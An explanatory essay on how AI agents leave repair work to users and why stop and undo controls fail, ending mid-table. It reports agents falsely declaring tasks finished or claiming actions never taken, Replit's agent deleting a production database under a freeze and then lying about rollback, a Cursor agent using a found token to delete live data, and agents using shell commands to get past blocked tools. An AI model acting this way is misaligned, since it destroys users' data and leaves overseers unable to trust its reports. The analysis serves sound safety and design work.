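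As with an approval prompt, the second date has to come from the page itself, not from the search agent. The specifications in the Magentic-UI studies didn't meet this standard because the researchers deliberately based them on the agent's record, so any requirement wrongly recorded as met was also ticked on the checklist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to people's misplaced confidence. It would be safer to show the picture and leave the requirement unticked until the parent or a separate program has compared the dates.

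If a program can read both dates reliably, it could also stop the purchase without involving the parent. The parent's attention is more useful for checking the assumption about nonrefundable tickets, because that depends on how likely the family's plans are to change. The list also has to stay short, because a parent who sees 15 requirements may check the easy ones and accept the rest.

Nobody has tested these two traces, and the third Magentic-UI study is a reason not to expect too much from a checklist.

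## Why does repair work fall on the user?

Suppose a parent finds the wrong date on the museum tickets. The parent usually has to work out where the error came from, get the agent to accept the correction, and make sure the rest of the plan changes too, even though the search agent made the mistake. Between people, the person who made the mistake tends to fix it.

### How people repair a conversation

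In everyday talk, speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) reports this finding from a large collection of recordings. The paper uses "repair" for any attempt to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, even when nobody has made a mistake, as when a speaker searches for a name.

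They also distinguished starting a repair from completing it. A listener who asks "Who?" starts a repair, and the speaker completes it by giving the name. Either party can do either part, and the same combinations are possible with an agent.

| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | In conversation | With the museum agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | The speaker says the wrong day and immediately replaces it | The search agent rereads the page and corrects its date |
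| Listener | Speaker | The listener asks which day, and the speaker gives the right one | The parent asks which Saturday, and the agent rereads the page and corrects its date |
| Speaker | Listener | The speaker can't remember a name, and the listener supplies it | The agent reports that it can't read the date, and the parent reads it |
| Listener | Listener | The listener replaces the speaker's word with a better one | The parent finds the wrong date and changes the booking by hand |

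Speakers get the first chance to fix a problem, either before they finish the sentence or in the brief gap before anyone else talks, and they usually complete these repairs on the spot. Listeners mostly wait for their own turn, and the repairs they start tend to take longer, though the listener may only need to say "Huh?" Schegloff and colleagues describe a "preference" for self-correction, meaning that conversation is structured this way, not that people enjoy correcting themselves.

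People also start repairs often, about once every 1.4 minutes, and in similar forms across widely separated languages, according to research cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026). Most misunderstandings therefore have little time to cause further trouble.

### What changes with an agent

An agent that takes its output to be correct has no reason to start a repair. The search agent passes on the wrong date as a fact, the calendar and payment agents use it, and the parent is the first to have reason to doubt it. By then the parent may have to both start the repair and carry it out.

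Abbaschian goes further, describing an AI agent as unable to notice its own misreading and as having no social reason to hesitate. The first claim is too strong. A coding agent can run a test, see it fail and change the code before the user sees anything, much as a speaker fixes a slip mid-sentence. This works when something in the environment signals a problem, which the misread museum page does not.

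Users may also start fewer repairs. Abbaschian cites an experiment in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. If that finding holds for agents that do long tasks, the user and the agent both do less repair than two people would.

People also work to prevent trouble. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed videos of visitors talking to a robot in a museum in 2022 and of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025. In both settings, people adjusted what they said because the machine might respond to any speech it heard. Both systems appear to have treated a silence as the end of a person's turn. ChatGPT could compose much better answers than the robot, but its users still worked to control when it talked.

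### How well agents judge their own work

Agents could take on more of the repair if they knew when they had failed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Three models attempted the tasks. A separate run of the same model then read each task and the finished code, and estimated the probability that the code was right.

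The table also shows how well the estimates separated good code from bad. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | Separation, ordinary review | Separation, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
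| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to handle. A user who learns that "73% sure" means about 35% can discount the number, and a standard statistical adjustment made GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates match its results almost exactly. The estimates' weak separation of successful from failed tasks is harder to handle, because it leaves the user with little help in deciding which results to check. In ordinary review, 72% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher.

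Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was right, reduced that share to 45%. In one task, a plausible one-line change failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later part of the program would drop the new information. Bug-hunting reviews cost about 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews.

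The gain was also partial because the instruction to find bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for right and wrong code by nearly the same amount. The model became more cautious but no better at telling right code from wrong. The other two models' estimates fell further for wrong code, though chance could explain the difference.

Doubts that arose during the work did not predict failure any better. When asked to judge unfinished attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of success at 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three-quarters of the way through. Its confidence fell slightly more in attempts that later succeeded than in those that failed.

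Kaddour and colleagues let the reviewers read the code but not run it, so an agent that can run tests may judge its work better. The tasks were also hard for these models. An agent that succeeds at nine tasks in ten can't be very overconfident on average, although it could still be as sure about the task it fails as about the other nine.

### Declaring a task finished

A web agent can leave a user with repair work by stopping too soon. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running agents on 519 tasks across seven websites they controlled. Each agent did every task twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered version with a problem such as a slow response, a decoy record or a false "Saved" message. The researchers designed each problem so that a competent user could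 detect and work around it. They judged success by the site's final data, not by what the agent reported.

Six of the agents read pages as text.

| Model | Success on normal sites | Success on altered sites | Runs on altered sites that the agent declared finished but had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
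| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

The last column's percentages are shares of the runs that an agent declared finished, not of all runs. The two Claude models declared only about 65% of their runs finished, while the other four did so almost every time. Even so, the Claude models' declarations were no more reliable than those of the Gemini models.

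These rates come from sites that the researchers had deliberately made difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often agents falsely report finishing a task in ordinary use. However, the agents also failed 28% to 67% of the tasks on the normal sites. Unless they declared far fewer runs finished on those sites, false completions must have been fairly common there too.

The most revealing alteration was a fake confirmation, in which the site reported success but saved nothing. Agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and ended the task after the false confirmation, without checking the order's status. It had completed the same return on the normal site. An agent that relies on a confirmation message will fail whenever the message is wrong, even if it did every earlier step correctly.

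People also did worse on the altered sites, but their performance dropped less than the agents' did. Their first-attempt success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on a subset of 140 tasks, while the agents' rates fell by 18 to 28 percentage points across the full set.

Labs have released stronger models since these tests. The research group Epoch AI tried six of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So even the newest models leave somebody with work to finish. It matters a great deal whether a model recognises that its work is incomplete, because users can deal with the gaps much more easily when they are warned about them than when the work is presented as finished.

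### What users say they have to do

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to find posts about agents that had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, such as by going beyond the request. They left out cases in which the agent was simply unable to do the job. The remaining 4,367 posts described 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories.

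In the largest category, 15% of the failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13% it ignored an explicit instruction, in almost 12% it departed from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan, and in 10% it reported actions it had not taken. One agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user discovered that it had left one unchanged.

The posts can't show how often agents fail, because people don't post about failures they haven't noticed. People also tend to write about unusual or frustrating experiences, and the language model missed about a third of the failures in a sample that two researchers checked by hand.

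The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read about five categories of failure, with an example of each, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Users generally thought the more serious categories were harder to notice. The correlation between the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Reporting actions that never happened and bypassing security controls were among the failures that users considered both serious and hard to notice.

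If these impressions are right, leaving the user to start the repair works worst for the most serious errors. But these are impressions from only 14 to 17 people per category, and the survey didn't test whether anyone noticed a real failure. The two ratings may also be linked, since a failure can seem more serious because it would be easy to miss.

Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than participants who only thought it plausible did. Experience may make people better at spotting problems. Or these participants may have missed the failures that were hard to notice, since people can only report failures they detected.

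Participants described how they would respond to each failure, and many of those with experience described what they had done. One compared the old and new versions of the code, discarded all the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. Another stopped an agent that kept expanding its task and did not use the resulting work. They rated these failures slightly serious and not at all serious, respectively, and both expected to delegate again.

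The low ratings suggest that some users treat repair as a normal part of using an agent. Asking people how bad the failures were may therefore miss much of the work. Asking them to recall failures may miss it too. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example, without showing any categories, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind.

People who had experienced the failure suggested longer-term changes, 36% of which were to the agent's instructions, such as stating the limits of the task more explicitly. Other suggestions were to restrict what the agent could do without asking, or to check more of its work by hand, especially after false reports. These are sensible responses, but they all give the user more to do on the next task.

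### When delegating saves time

One Reddit user complained that watching over an agent took several times longer than doing the work by hand. A simple account of the user's time shows how this can happen. Delegation saves time if

M > D + V + e × (d × R + (1 − d) × H).

- M is the time the task takes by hand.
- D is the time spent instructing the agent.
- V is the time spent checking the result.
- e is the chance that the result contains an error.
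- d is the share of errors that the user detects.
- R is the time needed to repair a detected error.
- H is the time lost to an error that the user misses.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent to do it takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 10. 30% of results contain an error, and the user detects 60% of the errors. Repairing a detected error takes 40 minutes, and a missed error adds 120. The expected time with the agent is then 5 + 10 + 0.3 × (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 120) = 36.6 minutes, which saves 23.4 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes and half of the results contain an error, the expected time is 61 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task by hand.

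In the less time-consuming case, missed errors account for 14.4 minutes and repairs for only 7.2. Checking more carefully saves time overall only if it adds fewer minutes than e × (increase in d) × (H − R). For example, raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% would save time if the extra checking took less than 0.3 × 0.3 × 80 = 7.2 minutes.

With an agent that errs only 5% of the time, the same improvement is worth 1.2 minutes, so a user may reasonably stop checking its work carefully on ordinary tasks. But if a missed error would take a 40-hour week to fix, the improvement is worth about 35 minutes even at that error rate.

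Accurate error reports can also save the user time. Suppose an agent still makes mistakes in 30% of its results but reports every one and raises no false alarms. If reading its report takes 2 minutes, the user can expect to spend 5 + 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 minutes, about half as much as before. No current agent reports its own errors this reliably, but the comparison suggests that a developer could save users a lot of time by improving an agent's reports, even if its work got no better.

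Some burdens don't fit neatly into the formula. Users can do other work while the agent runs, so only the minutes that need their attention matter. A missed error may also take up somebody else's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software development at 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but that some of the gain did not turn into more finished software. Code reviews took longer, and a larger share of updates needed revision. A developer who saves an hour by delegating could be shifting part of that work to a colleague.

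### What happens to developers' time in practice

The best-known direct test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the following changes in task time when developers could use AI.

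| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The lower pay of $50 an hour, instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some participants also found it hard to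 record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

These experiments measured the total time for a task, so they can't show how much of it was spent instructing, checking or repairing. The total also wouldn't include time spent fixing an error discovered months later. The early result is consistent with a heavy repair burden, but it doesn't prove that repair caused the slowdown.

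Developers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up are a poor substitute for timing them. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building a dashboard that their project doesn't need.

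METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. In the early 2025 trial, people thought AI had made them roughly a fifth faster when it had made them slower, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value in the survey, possibly because they knew about that result. People may make such misjudgements partly because repairs are easy to forget, as the recall test by Mittal and colleagues suggests.

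Researchers can also use people's records to estimate the time they spent, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did with one month of Claude Code sessions from seven staff members. This method infers time from the messages people typed, so it may miss checking they did outside the tool.

Newer models seem to save more time than older ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much time either model saved over working by hand. The task was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can time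 a program. The shorter checking time (V) makes delegation look better than it would on a task such as writing a legal summary, where checking means reading the sources.

### Moving the work back to the agent

The simplest remedy is for the agent to check the result before declaring the task finished. Yin and colleagues recommend that text-based agents do this by rereading the relevant part of the website. An agent that reopened the order after submitting a return would see that the order was unchanged despite a fake confirmation. For the museum tickets, the agent also has to check before paying, because finding the wrong date afterward is little help if the ticket is nonrefundable.

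A second review is less useful if it repeats the reasoning behind the first. The instruction to find bugs helped partly because it gave the reviewing model a different task. Developers could also use a different model as the reviewer, but Kaddour and colleagues found that models were overconfident about code from both their own family and others. GPT-5.2-Codex favoured its own code, rating it 23 percentage points higher, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code higher than its own.

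A model's internal activity might provide better warnings. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded this activity in three small open models as they worked on programming tasks, and trained simple predictors to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. On command-line tasks, the best predictor for the largest model scored 0.81 for separating successes from failures, compared with 0.63 for a method based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Methods that used internal activity did better in all nine combinations of model and task type. However, these models are much smaller than those in leading products, and the predictors must be trained on past attempts with known results. They also need access to the model's internals, so the company that runs a closed model would probably have to build them.

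Another approach is to require evidence with every claim of completion. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the system supply screenshots or short replays, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. The evidence should show the result, not just the action, so a screenshot of the order page is more useful than one of the "Buy" button, which shows only that the agent tried to buy something. An agent could also report a purchase as "submitted" until it has opened the order, and "confirmed" after that.

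With this kind of evidence, users don't have to prove the error, but they still have to notice it. People often miss mistakes that are visible in an agent's record, so better evidence may do more to shorten checking and repair than to raise the share of errors users detect.

Once the user notices a problem, the agent could do most of the remaining repair work. Zhu and colleagues call this shared repair and recommend dividing responsibility for recovery between the agent and the user. They also advise designers to focus on preventing the most serious errors, and to have agents acknowledge and explain their mistakes. They derived these principles from 106 papers on human-agent interaction, in areas such as negotiation, education and health. The evidence that the principles will work for agents doing long tasks is therefore mostly indirect.

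For the museum agents, shared repair could require little more effort from the parent than a listener makes by saying "Huh?" The parent could start by asking "Which Saturday?" The agent would then reopen the museum's page, report the date it shows, identify the later steps that relied on the wrong date, and propose a new slot.

When a user corrects an agent, the agent must reread the page before agreeing. Agents often fail to do this. Of the 17 people who rated this kind of failure for Mittal and colleagues, 15 had seen an agent defer to a user despite evidence to the contrary. If a parent is mistaken about a date and corrects the agent, it could apologize and make a new booking for the wrong day. The agent should therefore show the user what it found on the page before it changes anything.

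Shared repair saves limited time because it begins only after the user notices the error. In the 36.6-minute example, cutting the user's repair time from 40 minutes to 10 saves 5.4 minutes on average, but missed errors still add 14.4 minutes.

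## Why do stop commands and undo sometimes fail?

A user who has found an error may still be unable to stop the agent or undo what it has done. In the museum example, the family tries to stop the purchase a second too late.

### What 695 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, drew their incidents from two public databases of AI failures, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They found 979 records by searching for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. They removed 29 duplicates and checked the other 950 against the news reports behind them. They excluded 255 that involved no agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between an agent and a person.

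The researchers then sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, with some incidents counted under more than one. They coded autonomy as high when the agent led the work and people only delegated, approved or observed.

| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| User can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
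| Nobody notices the failure before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
| User doesn't know they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 25 |
| Insufficient control: user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| User becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |
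| Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 44 | 28 |
| Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent or transfer control doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair: nobody can undo or put right the result | 42 | 20 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |

These counts don't measure how common each failure is. The databases contain what journalists and users reported, so they over-represent dramatic failures and leave out most failures that companies caught internally or that nobody noticed. The search also missed some relevant records. In a random sample of 280 records that it had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing modes.

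Of the 60 incidents involving a failure of timely intervention, 54 occurred at high autonomy, the most lopsided split among the control failures. An agent that takes many steps unattended can easily finish something harmful before anyone looks. But part of this pattern comes from the definitions, because an incident counts as low autonomy only if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. Many low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants, and most high-autonomy incidents are more recent, so the two groups differ in more than autonomy.

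### Four cases, checked against first-hand accounts

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can direct from a messaging app. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it started clearing her inbox. In a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing. Over the next three minutes she tells it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while it continues to run commands. She had to run to her computer to end the process.

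Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, a step in which the software condenses a long session so that it can continue. She said her real inbox triggered compaction because it was much larger than the one she had tested. She wasn't certain of the full cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed something.

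Wang and colleagues say that more than 200 of her emails were irreversibly deleted. The deletion may have been reversible, because the screenshot shows a note in one of the agent's commands about moving old mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

The second case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. The agent deleted his production database, which held live business data. SaaStr reports that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a real freeze. Because the freeze existed only as a text instruction, the model could fail to follow it.

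The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reproduces his later post saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating development databases from production ones and working on a planning-only mode.

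On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets software use a service without a password, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live data and Railway's backups of it, and the deletion took nine seconds.

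Crane restored a three-month-old backup. He spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars that the system had no record of. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered all the data after Crane published his account.

Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, writes that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS was storing a token far more powerful than Crane realised. Crane also prints a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain itself can write a plausible explanation whether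 or not it is true.

The last case is the least well confirmed. In November 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported that it had wiped his D: drive while trying to clear one project's cache. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* gives the command as "rmdir /s /q d:\", which deletes everything on the drive without asking for confirmation or moving the files to the recycle bin. The user had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without approval. He couldn't recover the deleted files, though Slashdot reports that he had copies of most of them on another drive. The evidence is mainly the user's own posts and video, and Google said only that it was investigating. A post on Google's forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes a similar loss on a C: drive.

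| Case | What might have limited the damage | Why it didn't | What the user got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Stop messages from a phone | The agent kept running until Yue ended its process | Unclear, but the mail may have been in the trash |
| Replit | An instruction to change nothing | Nothing outside the model enforced it | The database, by rollback |
| PocketOS | A person stepping in | The deletion took nine seconds | All the data, after more than a day |
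| Antigravity | The recycle bin | The command skipped it | Almost nothing from the drive, but most files had copies elsewhere |

Lemkin and Crane both believed at first that they had permanently lost data that was later recovered. Early reports can therefore overstate how much damage is irreversible, and incident databases rely heavily on them. But recovery doesn't undo all the harm. PocketOS's customers still had to work through a Saturday without their bookings.

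### What a stop has to reach

A stop message sent in the conversation works only if it reaches the model and the model obeys it. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which documents a later version than Yue's, describes how delivery can be delayed. By default, the software delivers the message after the agent's current commands finish and before the model decides what to do next. Other settings hold the message until the whole run ends, or abort the run at once.

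A stop message that waits for the current command to finish can be delayed a long time. One command in Yue's screenshot includes a note to keep looping until everything old is gone. If a single command loops through the whole inbox, the message will arrive after the agent has deleted the last email. Yue's version may have worked differently, so this is only a possible explanation.

A stop is more reliable when the software around the agent recognises it and ends the run without involving the model. Within days of the incident, release notes from OpenClaw (2026) listed new phrases that trigger such a stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". These match two of Yue's messages, although the notes don't mention her. The phrase has to be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples. A user who types that in a panic may still be sending the model a request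 instead of triggering the stop.

A separate button or command avoids this guesswork because the user chooses which action they mean. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, for its Hermes agent, lists one command that kills all running background processes, another that saves a message for the next turn, and a third that gives the agent a note while it works. An ordinary pause is less disruptive than any of these because it saves the agent's place so work can continue.

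Ending the agent's process still leaves several things running or ready to run.

- **Requests already sent.** If the payment request has reached the museum, killing the agent only prevents it from seeing the reply. The parent then doesn't know whether the purchase went through, and a restarted agent might buy the tickets again. Payment systems can prevent this by giving each purchase a unique number and treating a second request with the same number as a repeat.
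- **Work handed to other people.** Wang and colleagues include an Australian telecommunications company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Halting the software did not recall the technicians already on the road.
- **Saved and scheduled tasks.** In February 2026, Willison (2026) noted that Claude Cowork would run a missed scheduled task once the computer woke up. With OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. Both features are useful after a crash or a flat battery, but they mean that shutting a laptop is not a dependable way to cancel a task. The software has to record that the user stopped it on purpose.
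- **Credentials.** The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived and sat in a file. Ending the agent's process would not have cancelled it, so the next agent to search the same files could have found and used it.

To withdraw an agent's access, the user has to cancel the token at the service that issued it. Tokens that expire quickly reduce the danger if the user forgets to cancel them. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

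Cancelling access also has limits. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft Copilot kept returning saved copies of material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. In another case they collected, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited the elevated permissions an engineer held for their job, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

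All these controls also depend on time. A stop prevents an action only if

n + s + h < w,

where n is the time a person needs to notice the problem, s the time to reach the control and use it, h the time the system takes to halt, and w the time before the action takes effect. Suppose somebody at PocketOS had been watching the agent and needed 20 seconds to understand the command, 5 to press a stop button and 1 for the agent to halt. They would have needed 26 seconds and had at most nine.

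A better stop button shortens s and h. It could have helped Yue, whose emails were deleted over several minutes, because halting the agent partway would have saved the rest. It would have done little for PocketOS, where a person could have had time to act only if w had been longer. Railway has since lengthened w to 48 hours by delaying every deletion.

### What undo needs

An undo button works only if the system kept what it needs to reverse the action. Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent is permitted to do, and that an interface can't add it afterwards. The four cases mostly support this conclusion. Replit and Railway could restore data because they had kept copies from before the failures.

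Five methods are common, and each protects against different mistakes.

| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The system saves a copy of an earlier state | The copy is too old, or the agent can delete it too |
| Staged changes | Changes wait in a holding area until a person accepts them | The person accepts them without looking |
| Delayed sending | A message or order waits before it leaves | Nobody checks during the delay |
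| Soft deletion | The system hides an item but keeps it for a while | A command skips this step, or the period runs out |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one, as a refund does | The other party refuses, or the effects have already spread |

Soft deletion existed in both the PocketOS and Antigravity cases, but only on the route that people normally take. A person deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, and a person deleting a file in Windows could usually recover it from the recycle bin. The agents used direct commands, which had no such protection. An undo feature for agents therefore has to cover every route to the data, including those designers expected only scripts and experts to use.

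Snapshots have a different weakness because restoring one also removes later work. Replit's guide warned that a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now return a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan. Users on that plan cannot undo an error this way if they discover it more than seven days later.

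People also need to know that an undo exists. SaaStr reports that the agent's false statement nearly prevented Lemkin from recovering his data. The product's own interface should show what users can restore, so that they don't have to rely on the agent that caused the problem.

Compensating actions are the weakest of the five because they depend on other people. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The member had never used the agent and had no control over it.

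### Sorting the steps of the museum booking

A step is reversible if the family can return everything to how it was, and compensable if they can't undo it but can make up for some or all of it. For several of the steps, the category depends on the museum's terms.

| Step | Type | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a slot | Nothing to reverse | Nothing has changed |
| Adding a calendar entry | Reversible | Delete the entry |
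| Placing tickets in the online basket | Reversible | Empty the basket |
| Emailing the grandparents about the visit | Compensable | Send a correction, and hope they haven't booked a train |
| Buying refundable tickets | Compensable | Request a refund, perhaps minus a fee |
| Buying nonrefundable tickets | Irreversible | The family can only ask for an exchange or try to resell them |
| Giving up an earlier booking for a sold-out day | Irreversible | Somebody else may already have the place |

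Whether a step can be undone can change with time. An email can be canceled while the mail service is still holding it, and refundable tickets usually stop being refundable some time before the visit. It can also depend on how the agent carries out the step. If the agent invites the grandparents through the calendar entry, the calendar may email them the date immediately, and deleting the entry won't retract that email.

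The agents should therefore do as much of the reversible work as possible first. They could choose the slot, fill the basket and check the calendar before buying the tickets and sending the email. If the family already has tickets for another day, the agent should secure the new ones before giving those up. Product designers can also move a step into a safer category, for example by holding each purchase for ten minutes and notifying the parent. The slot could sell out during the hold, just as it could while the agent waits for a parent's answer.

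### Damaged files, and a file system designed for undo

Files on the user's own computer are easier to protect than purchases because every change to them goes through one piece of software, the file system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (in "YOLO mode", an agent runs without asking) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate a way to cause it, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

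In the first two groups, 44% of the reports involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial work to fix, and 31% was easy to fix. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Like the incident databases, the collection doesn't measure how often agents damage files. People may also be more likely to report a loss they couldn't repair.

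The causes overlap with those in the four cases. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its working text during a long session, as Yue believes hers did. A more obedient model wouldn't fix the second problem, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has. In 77 reports the agent used shell commands to get around a restriction on its built-in tools, for example to delete a file after the product had blocked its delete tool.

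The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that controls the effects of commands instead of trying to judge their wording. It works as follows:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS puts the change in a holding area and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its files as though the change had happened.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
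3. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can reverse that decision too.
4. If a command tries to open a file that needs permission, such as one holding a password, YoloFS blocks it until the user answers, and refuses if no answer comes. This check has to come first, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept them itself.

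Keeping so many snapshots could slow a computer. YoloFS avoids this by storing the contents of changed files separately from a list of where each file currently appears. Renaming a large file changes only the list, and a snapshot is a mark in a running log. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS added 3.5 seconds, all spent accepting more than 100,000 changed files at the end.

The researchers tested agents on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter deleted documentation. They also gave the agents 112 routine file tasks and counted how often the agents needed the user.

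| System | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
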